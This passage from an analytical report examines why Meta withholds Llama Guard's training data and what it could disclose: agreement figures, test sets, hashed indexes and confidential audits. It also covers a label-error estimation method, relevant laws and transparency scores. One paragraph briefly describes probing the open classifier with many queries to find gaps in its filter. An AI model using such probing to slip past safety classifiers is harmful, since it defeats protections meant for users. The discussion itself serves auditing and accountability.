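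Privacy concerns are more serious for Llama Guard 3 Vision and its successor. Chi and colleagues don't say where their images came from, and their rule about identifying people in photographs suggests that some of the images show real people. Meta also trains its main models on user data. According to the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the data for Llama 4 included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant. Meta lists no such source for Llama Guard, but if the guard data included some of this material, publishing that data would be hard to defend.

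Someone might also use the data to look for gaps in the filter. If the training set had no examples about forged prescriptions, for instance, they might guess that the classifier would miss questions about them. But anyone can download Llama Guard's weights and test it on ten thousand such questions overnight, which is a more reliable way to find a gap than reading the data. This argument for withholding the data is stronger if Meta uses the same examples to train a private classifier for its own products, since outsiders can't test that one freely.

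The last argument for withholding the data is that labelling is expensive and a competitor could train on Meta's examples for free. Meta would probably lose little by releasing the 2023 labels, though the newer data may be worth more. It already gives away the finished classifier, and a competitor can use it to label new text or train it further, as NVIDIA did for Aegis. Meta also said at launch that it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers.

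Withholding training data is also the norm. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers includes the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

These arguments justify keeping some, perhaps many, responses and images private, but they don't explain why Meta has stopped reporting the number of examples in each category.

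### What Meta could disclose instead

The table lists six options, roughly from the least informative to the most.

| Disclosure | Label quality | Contamination | Policy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement figures and category counts | How consistent the annotators were | Nothing | Number of examples per category |
| Full labelling guideline | The rule to use when relabelling | Nothing | Which cases the examples should include |
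| Random sample for relabelling | An estimated error rate | Very little | Rough shares of common subjects |
| Test split | Errors in the test labels, and an estimate for training labels if the split was random | Very little | Rough shares, if the split was random |
| Overlap service or hashed index | Nothing | Exact matches and perhaps close variants | Nothing |
| Inspection under confidentiality | Error rates by category and annotator | Exact matches and close variants | Examples of every subject in the guideline |

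Meta could publish agreement figures and category counts with very little work if it kept each annotator's votes. If only one person judged each pair, there is no agreement figure to publish, but knowing that would also be useful.

In the first model card (copy on Hugging Face), Meta describes a taxonomy and a risk guideline as prerequisites for this kind of classifier, but announces the release of only the taxonomy. With the full guideline, outside annotators could apply Meta's rules to any text and tell whether a verdict they considered wrong conflicted with Meta's policy or only with their own. With the guidelines for both Llama Guard 3 and 4, they could also check whether a change in the rules explains the older model's poor score on the newer test.

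A random sample would give the first direct estimate of the error rate. If annotators relabelled 1,000 examples and found 10% wrong, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 12%. Rare categories need their own samples, because a random sample of 500 prompts from the first version would include only about three on self-harm.

The auditor, not Meta, should choose the sample. Meta could first publish a hash of the whole dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would then pick row numbers at random, and Meta would hand over those rows. To prove that the rows came from the hashed file, Meta would also need a hash for each row, or a scheme that combines the row hashes.

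Releasing old test sets may offer the best tradeoff. Inan and colleagues set aside about 3,500 pairs at random, so the error rate in that test set is a good estimate of the training set's. Outsiders could read the items behind the published scores and run newer versions of Llama Guard on them. The main drawback is that other developers might train on the items, which would spoil them as a test. This matters less for test sets that Meta has already replaced.

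None of these four options would show whether a particular benchmark question was in the training data. To make that possible, Meta could publish a hash of every training prompt, and outsiders could hash benchmark questions and look for matches. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so Meta would first have to standardise spelling and punctuation. It could also hash every run of, say, eight words. A 14-word question has seven of these, and a match on several would suggest a close variant.

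Meta could also offer a search service, which could find reworded questions too. An auditor would submit a benchmark, and Meta would report which of its items resemble the training data. Meta must have done something similar when it found the overlap with BeaverTails. With either option, outsiders would have to trust that Meta had hashed or searched the complete dataset.

Inspection under confidentiality would answer the most questions. An auditor working on Meta's computers could relabel, search and count the training examples without taking any text away. They could also retrain the classifier and compare its classifications with those of the released weights. A close match would be good evidence that Meta had shown them the right data. Retraining the first version would take little compute, because its original training run was short. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, so the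 auditor would need to publish the method and the figures as well as an overall opinion.

### Estimating wrong labels without seeing the data

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for estimating how many labels in a dataset are wrong when the examples must stay private. The dataset's owner computes a few numbers for each training example, and an auditor uses them to make the estimate.

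The method uses gradients. For one example and one label, the gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's loss on that label. Once a model has learned a wrong label, the gradient becomes tiny and the loss looks normal, so simpler checks miss the mistake. Li and colleagues therefore ignore the gradient's size and keep its pattern. For example *i* with label *y*, they divide the absolute values by their sum:

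q_i(y) = |g_i(y)| / Σ|g_i(y)|

This works because the gradient equals (1 − p) times a direction, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. At p = 0.999 the factor is 0.001, but the division cancels it out.

Suppose a harmless question about stain removal has the label "unsafe". The owner computes its pattern and measures how closely it resembles the average pattern of all examples labelled "unsafe" and of all those labelled "safe". The margin is the similarity to the average for its own label minus the similarity to the closest other average:

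m_i(y) = cos(q_i(y), μ_y) − max cos(q_i(y), μ_c), over all other labels c

The owner then changes the label to "safe" and repeats the calculation. If the margin is larger with the new label, the method flags the example. The share of flagged examples is the estimated error rate.

For K possible labels, the auditor needs 2K + 4 numbers per example, plus two per label overall. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", that is eight numbers per example, or about 112,000 for the first version's 13,997 prompts.

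On images, the method usually undercounts wrong labels, but most of the labels it flags are wrong. In one set of photographs with 39.4% wrong labels, it flagged 28.9% of the examples, and 97% of those flags were correct. When all the labels were right, it flagged at most 1.0% of the examples. Confident learning's estimates averaged 93% of the true error rate, compared with 74% for this method, but it required training four more models and more of its flags were false alarms.

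The results on text are much weaker, and Llama Guard classifies mostly text. The test closest to Llama Guard used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, trained on news articles. About 37% of the topic labels were wrong, but the method flagged only 5% to 8% of the examples. In another test, the model RoBERTa was trained to predict whether two questions meant the same thing, and 38.8% of the labels were wrong. Five training runs gave estimates of that share of 2.3%, 3.6%, 33.8%, 39.2% and 46.7%. In the run with the highest estimate, only 54% of the flagged labels were wrong.

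Li and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound for text models that have learned their wrong labels, but two of those five runs overcounted. Meta released only one trained model per version, so an auditor would get a single estimate and couldn't see how much it varied between runs.

Llama Guard 1 might be easier to audit than these models, because Meta trained it for only about one pass over the data and it may not have learned all the wrong labels in it. After two passes, the estimates for one set of image models were within 1.7 percentage points of the true values, but on some harder image sets the estimates were far too high at that stage. Nobody appears to have tested the method on a guard classifier.

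The method is also worse at finding the mistakes that matter most in safety data. It found 54% of the wrong labels that confused clearly different kinds of object, but only 28% of those that confused similar ones, such as two kinds of tree. The comparable mistakes in safety data are wrong labels on borderline questions about medicines or weapons. If the red team mistakenly labelled every question about lock-picking "unsafe", the method would probably flag few of them, because the wrong labels would be consistent with one another.

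An auditor must also trust the owner to compute the numbers as specified, which Li and colleagues assume. A dishonest owner could leave out doubtful examples or correct their labels before computing them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show on images that checks can miss many deliberately altered labels when they rely on a model trained on those labels.

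Llama Guard's open weights would make cheating harder. If Meta handed over a few randomly chosen examples, the auditor could use the public model to recompute some of the numbers for those examples. If Meta also supplied the sums behind the average patterns, the auditor could recompute all of them. This would catch invented numbers, but it wouldn't show that Meta had included every training example.

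The numbers reveal little about images. Li and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct pictures from them, and its reconstructions were no better than the average picture of each class. Text may be less private when the weights are public. If Meta used one fixed list of harm categories for the calculation, anyone could compute the same numbers for a public prompt and look for a match among Meta's numbers. That would make the data less confidential, but it would also let auditors check for contamination.

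### What the law and the 2026 commitments require

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Llama Guard outputs a verdict and a category code, so it probably doesn't meet that definition, although the Llama models it is built on do. Even if the rule applied, Meta would have until August 2027 to publish the summary, because all known versions of Llama Guard were released before August 2025. The summary would cover the sources and approximate amounts of data, but it wouldn't show whether the labels were right.

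California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the Civil Code, comes closer to what an auditor wants. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online, including the number of data points (at least as a range), the types of labels, any cleaning, and whether the developer used synthetic data. For Llama Guard 4, even a range for the total would be more than Meta has disclosed.

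It is unclear whether the law covers Llama Guard. The law firm ECJ quotes it as applying to systems that generate "derived synthetic content, such as text, images, video, and audio". Llama Guard generates text, but most people would not call the word "unsafe" synthetic content.

Systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity" are also exempt. California's privacy law defines this phrase in terms of detecting security incidents, resisting malicious or illegal actions, and protecting people's physical safety. Blocking requests for help with fraud fits that definition, but Llama Guard also blocks erotica and flags poor financial advice, which fit less well, so it may not qualify.

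If the law does apply, Meta can't rely on a trade-secret exemption, because the law has none, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. The firm adds that forced disclosure might be an unconstitutional taking of property. In any case, the law requires only a high-level summary, which need not include agreement figures, counts per category or overlap with tests.

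The newest US commitments are voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies agreed in September 2026 to terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Meta is one of the six. An audit under the accord would not necessarily cover Llama Guard's data, because an auditor of internal controls might check that Meta has a procedure for reviewing safety labels without reading any of the labels.

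### Meta's scores for data transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 points in 2024 to 31 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers changed the indicators between the two editions and made several stricter, so the totals are not directly comparable.

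The index assessed Meta for Llama 4, not for Llama Guard, but it covers much of the same kind of information:

| Area | Meta's score | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 4 of 12 | Acquisition methods, web crawler, sources of user data, notice to users |
| Data processing | 0 of 3 | – |
| Data properties | 1 of 5 | Size of the training data |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave Meta no points for disclosing the instructions it gives to people who create or label data. Meta also received none for reporting the overlap between training and test data, but none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this, not even IBM, which scored 95 overall. Meta's statement about BeaverTails for Llama Guard 2 would not have been enough, because the indicator requires the amount of overlap for every test and the method used to measure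 it.

Another indicator measures whether an outside party has direct access to the training data. A company can earn the point without publishing any of the data by naming one financially independent organisation with such access, but Meta named none.
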